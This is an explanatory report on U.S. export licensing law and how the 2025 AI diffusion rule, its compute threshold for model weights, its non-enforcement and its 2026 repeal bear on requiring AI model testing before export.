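# Export controls on AI model weights as a way to require testing

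## How U.S. export licensing works and where model weights fit

No general U.S. law requires developers to test a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, before releasing it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a way for AI companies and the government to work together on the release of such models, but participation is voluntary, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained on Mondaq (2026). The government has much stronger power over technology that leaves the country. It can require a license for an export and attach conditions to that license. Could it use this power to make developers test a model before sending it abroad or running it on foreign servers?

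To export a model, a developer would send its weights abroad. These are the numbers the model learns in training, and they help determine its output for any input. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reports that producing them takes vast amounts of data and computing power. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, together make up the entire working model, according to a footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

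Anyone who holds a copy of both can therefore run the model on their own hardware for as long as they like. They can also train it further, remove the refusals the developer trained into it, and pass it on, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. An ordinary customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back, but never receives the weights. The AI company Anthropic was able to disable two of its models for every user in June 2026 because the users had no copies.

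An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model a set of programs with hidden security flaws and count how many it finds and exploits, or ask biologists to judge whether its answers would help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. They may also try to get around the model's safeguards, since a model that refuses a plain request sometimes complies with a reworded one. In the debate over export licensing, "evaluation" mostly means a test of whether a model could be misused for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

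### The statute and the order of questions

Congress granted the licensing power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the act as the Commerce Department's primary authority over "dual-use" exports, meaning items with both civilian and military uses. In the act's statement of policy, Congress told the department to restrict exports only after considering the effect on the U.S. economy, and only as far as necessary to keep other countries from military gains that would harm U.S. national security, and to further U.S. foreign policy or meet international obligations. The statement also lists specific dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

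The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency within the department, turns the statute into detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and decides on licenses. In BIS's *Part 732* the agency gives exporters a series of steps for working out their obligations. Suppose that a developer in California wants to copy the weights of an unpublished model to a server in Malaysia. In simplified form, it has to ask:

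1. Are the weights subject to the EAR at all?
2. Are they on the control list?
3. Does the destination, the end user or the end use call for a license?
4. Does a license exception apply?
5. If not, will BIS grant a license, and on what terms?

### Are weights an "item"?

BIS's *Part 734* claims jurisdiction over all items in the United States and all U.S.-origin items wherever they are. A foreign-made product can also fall under the EAR if it contains more than 10 or 25 percent controlled U.S. content, depending on the destination, or if its maker used specified U.S. technology or equipment. BIS calls rules based on the use of such technology or equipment foreign direct product rules, and until November 2026 it had one for advanced weights that companies trained abroad on controlled chips.

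The EAR do not cover exports that another department exclusively controls, such as weapons on the U.S. Munitions List, which the State Department controls. They also generally exclude information and software that the owner has published, the results of fundamental research, and the contents of patents. The developer in the example has published nothing, so its weights are subject to the EAR if they are an "item."

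In BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the EAR, "item" means commodities, software and technology. A commodity is any article, material or supply, such as a chip, except software and technology. Software is one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into executable form. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. BIS adds that information outside this definition is not subject to the EAR, with a narrow exception for boycott rules. Weights are a file of numbers, so they are subject to the EAR only if they count as software or technology.

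Model weights don't fit either definition neatly. They resemble software in that a computer loads them and cannot run the model without them. But they contain no sequence of instructions in the ordinary sense. They are numbers that a separate program reads and uses to do the arithmetic, which makes them closer to that program's data.

Technology looks more promising because the definition covers information in any form and mentions "models, formulae, tables". The word "models" is weak evidence, since Mayer Brown's Mondaq article traces it back to at least 1996, long before today's AI systems. A harder problem is that technology must be necessary *for* some item. One answer is that weights are necessary for operating the model, which works if the rest of the model counts as software. Another is that they are necessary for making a controlled item that the model could help a user build, but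 BIS would then have to name that item. Mayer Brown raised this problem with the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which did not identify any item for which the models were necessary.

BIS uses both "necessary" and "required" in the EAR, although Mayer Brown contrasts the statute's "necessary" with the EAR's "required." "Necessary" appears in the general definition of technology, while "required" is a stricter test for many entries on the control list. Technology is "required" only if it is peculiarly responsible for taking a product to the controlled level of performance. In BIS's example, a product becomes controlled at 400 MHz. Production methods that get a manufacturer to 399 MHz are not "required" technology, but the additional methods used to reach 400 MHz are. Such a threshold is easy to state for a processor's clock speed, but someone would first have to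 choose one for a model's weights.

On balance, the case for treating weights as technology is stronger. A Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, and it cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who calls them "the actual technology item itself". BIS also treated advanced weights as technology in January 2025, when it created an entry for them, ECCN 4E091, in the technology group of its list, but it has since deleted that entry. A developer cannot settle the question by asking BIS to classify its weights, because the agency warns that nobody may rely on a classification as a ruling that an item is subject to the EAR.

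### Four ways to move an item

"Export" covers more than shipping something across a border. BIS defines four relevant kinds of movement, and the developer's weights could be moved in all four ways.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner | The developer uploads the weights from California to the Malaysian server |
| Reexport | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | The developer copies the weights from Malaysia to a server in Japan |
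| In-country transfer | A change of end use or end user within one foreign country | The developer hands the Malaysian copy to a local company |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The developer shows the weights to an engineer in California who is there on a work visa |

The upload is the simple case because it is an export whether the weights count as software or technology. Some transfers are excluded, including certain encrypted ones.

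The classification of weights determines whether showing them to the engineer on the work visa counts as an export. A deemed export can involve technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, but BIS expressly excludes object code, the form that a machine executes. If weights are technology, showing them to the engineer is an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If they are software closer to object code, it is not an export. Citizens, green-card holders and certain other people protected by U.S. immigration law, such as refugees, are not foreign persons, so a developer can show them the weights freely. For everyone else, the test is "release", which BIS defines as an inspection that reveals the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. Using a password or decryption key to cause a release requires the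 same authorization as exporting the technology or source code itself.

An in-country transfer can occur even when the item stays in place. BIS's November 2026 rule on advanced chips treats a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one as a transfer that needs authorization, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data center operator can therefore need a license for chips it installed long ago if its customers change.

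### Two routes to a license requirement

Most exports from the United States need no license. BIS cautions exporters that an item can be "subject to the EAR" without needing one. A license is required only where another part of the regulations says so, which happens in two main ways.

The first is by entry on the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with five product groups, lettered A to E. An item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) begins with its category and group, so the 4 in 4E091 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. For most entries, the exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries to see whether the destination requires a license, regardless of the buyer's purpose.

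In November 2026, for example, BIS began to require a license for specified advanced chips, and servers containing them, going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies to these destinations regardless of how the chips will be used. Recipients with a U.S. headquarters or a U.S. parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

Weights no longer have their own entry on the list. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, and the rule it published on November 19, 2026 removed ECCN 4E091, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99, and exporters can send these to most of the world without a license. The developer's weights now belong in that class unless another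 entry describes them. The developer can therefore send the weights to the Malaysian server without a license or an exemption, although the advanced chips in that server need one or the other to get there.

The other route depends on who will receive an item and what they will do with it. BIS lists foreign parties to whom exporters may not send specified items without a license, and it restricts certain uses. Some restrictions cover only particular items. A new one, section 744.24, covers advanced chips and related software and technology. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The units are of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of what a chip can compute.

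Other restrictions apply to every item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. One covers use by military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The California developer would need a license if it knew that such a service would run the model on the Malaysian server, even though no list entry mentions weights.

BIS defines "knows" more broadly than everyday speech does. The term includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS infers that awareness when a company consciously disregards or willfully avoids the facts, so declining to ask who its customer is doesn't protect a developer. BIS can also remove any doubt by notifying an individual company in writing that a specific transaction needs a license, in what exporters call an is-informed letter.

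### Exceptions, review and breach

An exporter that needs a license may be able to proceed without applying for one under a license exception, which is a standing permission to export under stated conditions. BIS decides how widely to offer these exceptions and can rule them out. Section 744.24 allows none unless BIS provides otherwise, while the five-country chip rule allows a few.

If no exception fits, the developer applies for a license. BIS consults other departments, mainly State, Defense and Energy. Disputes between them can go up to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant-secretary-level officials decide by majority vote. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from the position that it should refuse the license, whereas case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. BIS can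 switch from one policy to the other without changing the license requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did so in January 2026 for certain chips going to China and Macau.

BIS can grant a license application, deny it, or return it without action. It may return an application because, for instance, an exception already covers the export or the item lies outside Commerce's jurisdiction. Before denying an application, BIS sends the applicant a letter with its reasons, and the denial follows 45 days later unless the applicant gives a response that BIS accepts. If BIS grants the license, it may attach conditions that bind the exporter after the item has left.

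Ignoring those conditions violates the EAR, just as exporting without a license does. Under ECRA, a willful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Even without a criminal case, BIS can impose a civil penalty for each violation of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also revoke the license and bar the company from exporting anything subject to the EAR. Such a ban could cost a developer with customers around the world far more than the fine.

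## Which weights the January 2025 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put model weights on the control list only once. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the AI diffusion rule. The official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), appeared two days later, and exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. BIS later dropped the rule, but it remains the agency's only detailed attempt to separate the weights that need a license from those that don't.

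Most of the rule dealt with chips. It required a license to export advanced chips to any country and capped the computing power that most countries outside a group of close allies could import. Data center operators that BIS had approved had higher limits.

The January 2025 rule has a preamble, in which the agency explains its reasons, followed by amendments to the regulations. The two conflict on several points about weights, and only the amendments are binding.

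### The test in ECCN 4E091

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights, or "parameters," of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion of them. (In the preamble BIS wrote "more than" 10^26, but no real model is likely to land exactly on the line.)

A developer had to count the operations in the main training run and in any later training, including fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Collecting and cleaning the data didn't count. BIS showed the method on a simple network with N parameters. Running one piece of data forward through the network takes 2N operations, and working backward to adjust the parameters takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. For a large language model, each piece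 of data is a token (a word or part of one), so a model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability at much lower cost. BIS accounted for this by requiring developers to add operations to a model's total if more than 10 percent of its training operations involved unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations spent training it.

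This could produce the odd result that a smaller model's weights are covered and a larger model's are not. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, half of them on unpublished text generated by the developer's larger closed-weight model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Adding the two gives the small model a total of at least 1.1 × 10^26, so its weights fall under the entry. The larger model's weights do not, because its own total is below the threshold.

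Weights at or above the threshold could still escape control in three ways:

1. **Publication.** The entry did not cover weights that the developer had published, meaning made available to the public without restriction.
2. **Closed models below the published frontier.** Note 2 to the entry freed any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model.
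3. **Closed models built on published ones.** Note 1 freed these if the developer had added only a limited amount of training.

Under Note 2, BIS would judge the ability of the most advanced published model from an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). It would then estimate how many operations someone would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was not controlled. In effect, the threshold was 10^26 operations or BIS's estimate, whichever was higher, and it would rise as companies published stronger models.

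In the preamble, BIS described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open one, but the exclusion in the note depends on the number of training operations, not on capability. A developer with better secret methods could therefore train a closed model well ahead of anything published while staying below P, and a less efficient developer could need a license for a model that took more than P operations to train but was worse than the published one.

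In the official text, the entry sets the Note 1 allowance for additional training at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. The preamble also gives 25 percent but puts the number of operations at 2 × 10^25, which may be a slip, since the entry's figure is exactly a quarter of 10^26. Mondaq gives the allowance as 10^25 operations or 10 percent, whichever is higher, but the entry uses 10 percent only in the rule on data generated by another model.

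In Note 1, the base for the percentage is "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", which most naturally means P, not the operations used to train the particular model that the developer started from. BIS's terms for approved data centers support this reading, because they explicitly use the other base, limiting fine-tuning to 25 percent of the training operations of the original model. The reading is not certain, because BIS defined "operations" in a separate Technical Note 2, and Note 1 could be referring to that note instead.

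### Three cases

**A closed model at 3 × 10^26 operations.** The developer trained this model from scratch and has kept its weights private. The total is three times the threshold, and Note 1 doesn't apply because the developer didn't build on a published model. The weights would therefore need a license unless P was higher than 3 × 10^26. In January 2025 it almost certainly was not, since BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If another company later published a model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the weights would no longer need a license.

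Suppose a closed model was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and a published one with 2 × 10^26. If nobody has published a more efficient way to reach the published model's level, P is 2 × 10^26, and the closed model's weights need no license because it is below that figure. If published methods could already produce a model as capable as the published one with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, P is 1.2 × 10^26 and the closed model needs a license. BIS added that the figure "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements," so a new method published after BIS had settled on 2 × 10^26 would not bring the closed model back under control.

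Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a published model trained with 4 × 10^26, and does not publish its version. The total is 4.3 × 10^26, far above the threshold. But if P is 4 × 10^26, the company may add up to a quarter of that, or 10^26 operations, so its weights are not controlled. Mondaq's figures lead to the same result, since 10 percent of 4 × 10^26 is 4 × 10^25. If the company had added 5 × 10^25, the weights would be controlled under Mondaq's figures but not under the official text.

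The third case changes if the published model took more computation to train than its capabilities required. If an efficient developer could match the model with 10^26 operations, the allowance falls to 2.5 × 10^25 operations and the fine-tune exceeds it. The company would then need a license to export its version, although anyone abroad could download the original.

A company could not work out P from its own records. BIS let exporters classify their own models using its published guidance or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the U.S. AI Safety Institute (the government testing body later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI). They could also ask BIS to classify a model.

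### Who could receive the weights

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of most of the amendments, contains the licensing provisions. Section 742.6(a)(13) required a license to export, reexport or transfer covered weights to or within any country, including close allies such as Canada and Britain.

BIS then divided recipients by where they or their ultimate parent companies were headquartered. It listed 18 favored destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. If a recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered anywhere else, BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. That presumption would have applied to a Brazilian company's subsidiary in Paris but not to a French company's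 branch in Brazil.

The law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* (2025) that BIS would presume approval for recipients from the favored group. BIS promises this in one part of the preamble, but in another it says it will apply a presumption of denial to every application for such weights. The binding provision on weights, section 742.6(b)(14), contains only the presumption of denial for everyone else. BIS did include a presumption of approval for the favored group in the provision on chips.

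The disagreement would have mattered little in practice, because most exports to the favored group needed no license application. BIS created License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), the only exception available for covered weights. It allowed exports to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a favored destination, wherever the companies were located, except in Macau or a country under a U.S. arms embargo. The facility storing the weights had to meet BIS's security conditions.

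The California developer could have used AIA to store weights covered by ECCN 4E091 in its own Malaysian data center, or in one run there by another American company or a Japanese one, provided the data center was secure enough. Sending them to a Malaysian company's data center would have required a license that BIS expected to refuse.

Under section 740.27, the security conditions appear to have applied to recipients in the favored countries too, although Mondaq presents them as applying to recipients elsewhere. The section's opening authorization for favored destinations covers chips and related software and technology. Weights qualify only through a separate paragraph, which contains the conditions, so a facility in London would also have had to meet them.

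The conditions were due to apply from January 15, 2026, and they were demanding. They came from three paragraphs of BIS's guidelines for approved data centers:

| Paragraph | Subject | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The building and its systems | Federal security standards at their "high" level, a yearly outside assessment, no windows in server areas, and either a constant guard patrol or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response |
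| 15 | Protection of AI systems | Dedicated storage devices for the weights, usage logs, and limits on how fast data can leave through any interface |
| 18 | Staff | Background vetting and a program to detect insider threats |

One condition in paragraph 15 addressed slow theft of the weights. The operator had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and work out how much data it needed to send. An interface through which someone could extract the weights within six months could offer only narrow functions, such as answering prompts. A model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes two terabytes. Copying that much in six months would require a steady transfer of about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

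BIS imposed no new limits on foreign access to models through applications or application programming interfaces, which let other programs send prompts to a model. It wanted to control where the weights were stored while still letting the rest of the world use the models.

### Foreign training, foreign employees and cloud customers

BIS used a foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), to cover weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Without it, a company could have avoided the license requirement by training its model outside the United States. If a foreign data center or a major component of it, such as its chips or servers, was subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced computing items, any covered weights produced there were subject to the EAR too. The rule applied to weights going anywhere in the world.

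A French company that trained a closed model in France with 2 × 10^26 operations on such chips would have needed BIS's permission to send the weights to a Brazilian customer, even if no American had worked on the model and the weights had never been in the United States. The company could have used AIA to send them to its own branch in Brazil if the branch met the security conditions. BIS also made clear that some further training on other equipment would not exempt the weights from the rule.

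By BIS's account, the rule reached most foreign frontier developers. BIS wrote that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign companies were training or planned to train advanced models on equipment made with U.S. technology. The rule would not have covered a foreign developer that trained entirely on equipment outside the EAR.

BIS waived the license requirement for some deemed exports, such as showing weights to an engineer on a work visa. Under section 742.6(a)(13), the recipients had to be "permanent regular employees" of companies that were headquartered in the United States or another favored destination, or that had an ultimate parent there. Their nationality didn't matter, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer could have worked with the weights without a license. The exemption did not cover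 every visitor or temporary worker, though the preamble refers more loosely to people "employed by" such companies.

Cloud providers presented another problem because a foreign company can set up a subsidiary in the United States and rent an American provider's chips there to train a model. The provider gives the finished weights to the subsidiary without sending them abroad, but the subsidiary can then send them to its parent in seconds.

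BIS responded with a new "red flag," a warning sign in its guidance for exporters. It applied when a provider helped train a covered model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the favored group. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights, but it did not have to find out what the model could do. If the customer did intend to export them, the provider was supposed to apply for a license or tell the customer that one was necessary. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise aid and abet a violation.

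### Why BIS chose 10^26 and spared open weights

BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of training data and computation. Experts disagreed about how to divide a given amount of computation between a bigger model and more data, but BIS saw a general consensus that, for a fixed architecture, more computation goes with better performance. It also noted that developers set a budget of operations before training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will cross a threshold.

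BIS drew the line at 10^26 training operations largely because it thought that controlling the weights of models trained with fewer would achieve nothing. Such weights were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered models of this kind too. Even so, BIS said these models had shown "concerning capabilities" and that government experts expected the next generation, at 10^26, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

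BIS said it controlled weights rather than another part of a model because weights are easy to copy, a model's safeguards are easy to remove, and weights are hard to produce from scratch. Outsiders may be able to reconstruct a model's architecture and supporting code, but without the weights they would need thousands of advanced chips to train their own. BIS feared that after a single leak, a terrorist organization could permanently keep all of a model's capabilities.

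BIS left open weights out of the rule for several reasons, even though a terrorist organization can download them too. The EAR already exclude published technology and software, and BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computation and partly because developers of closed models had better secret methods. It also thought that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Small companies had built products on them, such as leading translation tools, and independent researchers could study their dangers and develop defenses. BIS said the government would keep watching for greater risks.

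Open weights also explain why Note 2 excludes closed models that are weaker than open ones. A thief has little reason to steal a model when a more powerful one is free to download, so BIS saw no point in burdening the weaker model's owner.

Mondaq reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the test. In the preamble, BIS wrote that no *open-weight* model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it made no such direct statement about closed models. It did describe models at 10^26 as the next generation, which suggests that it thought existing closed models were below that threshold too. Mondaq's reading is therefore a fair inference.

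### Security checks but no model tests

The amendments did not require developers to evaluate what a model could do before exporting its weights. A company could have used License Exception AIA to export a model that nobody had tested for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as long as the recipient qualified and the facility was secure.

The rule did require security testing of data centers. Paragraph 14 included a federal security control, CA-8(3), under which testers try to get past a facility's physical defenses. The yearly outside assessment checked the data center against security standards. In paragraph 11, which applied to approved data centers, BIS asked for ongoing "monitoring, evaluation, and end user due diligence", but the operator was to evaluate its own compliance. Paragraph 15 also incorporated the best practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*,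 a National Security Agency information sheet on keeping AI systems secure. Any duty to test a model would have had to come from that sheet.

The benchmark comparison in Note 2 was the closest the rule came to a capability evaluation. Calculating P required measuring how capable the most advanced published model was. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department were obvious government candidates for this work, but BIS did not require them to publish an opinion. The benchmarks tested general abilities rather than dangerous skills, and their only effect was to free closed models from control. An alarmingly high score on a biological weapons test would not have subjected a closed model to the license requirement.

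BIS saw the rule as a way to gain time for safety work. It expected that slowing the spread of weights would give the government and developers a better understanding of each generation's risks, and time to develop safeguards, before the weights reached the rest of the world. But it left the studies needed for this understanding to others. BIS required licenses worldwide partly so that it could impose conditions, and it could have made such studies a condition of individual licenses, but the rule includes no such condition.

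### Is training compute a good test of danger?

The rule drew 67 public comments, according to the Federal Register's record of it (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2025). *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* describes pushback from allies and American AI companies who argued that the rule would hurt competitiveness and innovation. Much of the early opposition had little to do with how BIS measured models, but the threshold also has weaknesses, several of which follow from what BIS wrote.

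The rule's threshold counts the operations used to train a model, but developers keep learning to get more out of the same number of operations. BIS limited its claim about performance to a *fixed* architecture, and developers change their architectures. It also cited closed developers' better methods to explain why their models beat open ones trained with the same resources. Two models trained with 10^26 operations can therefore differ widely in what they can do. If methods become twice as efficient, a developer can build the equivalent of a 10^26 model with 5 × 10^25 operations and export its weights without restriction under the rule.

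BIS warned about models trained on the functions of chemical compounds or on biological sequences, which could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model is dangerous largely because of its training data, and its developer might need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train it. In that case the entry would not cover it, but would cover a much larger model that was good at translation and poor at chemistry.

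The count of training operations also stops when training ends, but a user can often get better results from the same weights by letting the model work longer or connecting it to other software. A company might train a model below the threshold in January and discover in June that the model can break into computer networks with the right tools, even though the count has not changed.

Still, a count of operations has practical advantages over a direct test of danger. A developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training begins, so it can plan for a license months before the model is finished. It can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of data, and an auditor can check the estimate against records of which chips ran and for how long. Test results are easier to dispute because they depend on how hard the testers tried, and a developer that wanted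 to avoid a license would have a reason not to try very hard. A rule that covered only dangerous models would also be circular, since someone would have to test every model to find out which ones needed testing.

BIS wrote that better measures of capability than this proxy might become available and that it would consider them. The rule on data from other models also shows that BIS had thought about at least one way a small model could acquire a large one's abilities.

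Another, more basic defense of the threshold is that BIS wanted to identify weights that a foreign adversary could not easily get elsewhere, not every dangerous model. It therefore made sense to ignore models already available around the world, whatever they could do. This supports the threshold as a guard against theft, but not as a way to decide which models need testing. A freely available model can still be dangerous, and under Note 2 its publication would have removed controls on closed models of similar scale, however dangerous they were.

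How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a model above the compute threshold. If the model must be evaluated, the developer of a harmless one spends some time and money on a test that can then clear it. The January 2025 rule instead set a presumption of denial for exports to most of the world, and developers could not overcome it by passing a test. Both approaches miss small dangerous models because these fall below the threshold. A testing requirement meant to catch them would need a second trigger, such as the kind of data a developer used or the results of an earlier test.

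## How the rule was dropped in 2025 and repealed in 2026

BIS never enforced the January 2025 rule, but the rule was part of federal law for 22 months. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced a rescission in a press release and said it had told its enforcement officers not to apply the rule. ECCN 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, for another eighteen months, and was still there in June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued its order on two Anthropic models. News reports often treated the 2025 announcement as if it had repealed the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), for example, reported that the department "has rescinded" it.

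BIS added to the confusion by issuing two versions of its press release. In one it said it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other that it had "initiated" one. The second was more accurate, because BIS still had to publish a notice in the Federal Register to remove the rule's text, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted at the time. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) also correctly described the announcement as a signal that the department intended to rescind the rule.

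BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged diplomatic relations. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes another statement in which BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

These complaints fit the controls on chips better than the control on weights. The caps on computing power affected most of the world's governments and every large buyer of chips, whereas BIS had known of few if any models that met the test in ECCN 4E091. In its stated reasons, BIS did not dispute the compute threshold or its own earlier view that stolen weights could be dangerous. It is therefore hard to tell from those reasons whether BIS objected to controlling weights or simply dropped that control along with the rest.

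### The Government Accountability Office's decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announced rescission was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. Under this 1996 law, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it. If the announcement was a rule, BIS should have submitted it.

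GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in decision B-337935, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It considered separately two things that BIS had announced together. The planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress had nothing to review. Commerce had told GAO that the press release only began the process and that the January 2025 rule would remain in the Code until the process ended. But the instruction not to enforce the rule was final, and GAO found that the instruction was itself a rule.

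The Congressional Review Act takes its broad definition of "rule" from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. The definition includes agency statements that carry out policy and apply to the future. GAO found that the press release fit this definition because Commerce used it to tell every company subject to the January 2025 rule how it would treat the rule from then on.

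Commerce objected that the release was not a final agency action, relying on a 2018 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington. GAO replied that the court's test determines when a private party can sue an agency, not when Congress can review the agency's actions. GAO also saw no sign that the instruction was provisional, since Commerce had not asked for comments on it or called it a draft.

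The harder question was whether an exception applied. The act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. Commerce argued that it had only decided how to use its enforcement staff, and it cited earlier GAO decisions that applied the exception. In one, GAO found that the Justice Department's "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who entered the country illegally did not change anyone's legal rights, because illegal entry was already a crime.

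GAO distinguished these cases from Commerce's announcement, which had suspended a whole set of duties for everyone. In practice, companies no longer had to get licenses for weights, check whether cloud customers planned to export them, or meet the conditions of a license exception. GAO compared the announcement to one by the National Credit Union Administration, which had told certain credit unions that they no longer had to report their overdraft fee income. GAO also relied on Commerce's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

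Commerce's argument has some force. GAO itself accepted that the January 2025 rule remained legally in effect, so the announcement did not change companies' legal duties. Nor did the Justice Department's policy change the duties of the people it affected. The two policies differ mainly in degree. An agency that prioritizes some cases still leaves companies a reason to comply, whereas BIS had promised to bring no cases, with no end date.

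GAO concluded that Commerce had to submit the announcement to Congress and GAO before it could take effect. GAO did not order BIS to start enforcing the rule and has no power to do so. Congress could have passed a resolution to cancel the non-enforcement policy, but the president would have had to sign it or Congress override his veto. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that the decision left companies to make their own risk-based choices about compliance.

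Suppose that in June 2026 a developer wanted to send closed weights trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to a Malaysian company, and that no published model was strong enough to exempt them from control. The regulations still required a license, with a presumption of denial, but BIS had announced that it would not enforce the requirement. If a later administration had brought a case, the developer could have argued that it relied on the announcement, but it could not have shown that the export was authorized, because the announcement was not a license.

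### The withdrawn draft and the formal repeal

BIS first tried to replace the rule early in 2026. On February 26 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). According to the government's published agenda, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the January 2025 changes and issue a more streamlined framework for deploying American AI technology abroad. Rescinding "portions" of the changes could have left the control on weights in place.

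BIS withdrew the draft about two weeks later. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the White House office announced the withdrawal on March 13. Its author could not say why BIS had withdrawn the draft.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule mostly about chips, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (RIN 0694-AK50, 91 FR 74970). BIS released the new rule on November 15, filed it for public inspection the next day, and published it on November 19, when it took effect. Its main new provisions restrict data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

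The official text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of the usual "artificial intelligence" or "AI." A footnote attributes this to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the wording differs, so when Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed the control on "Super Intelligence (SI) model weights," it means ECCN 4E091.

BIS removed four provisions that mattered for weights:

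| Provision | What it had done |
|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 | Put closed weights trained with 10^26 or more operations on the control list |
| Foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l) | Extended the control to weights trained abroad on chips made with U.S. technology |
| License Exception AIA | Let companies from favored countries receive covered weights without an individual license, if they stored them securely |
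| Data Center Validated End User authorization | Approved particular data centers in advance, under guidelines that also supplied the security conditions for weights |

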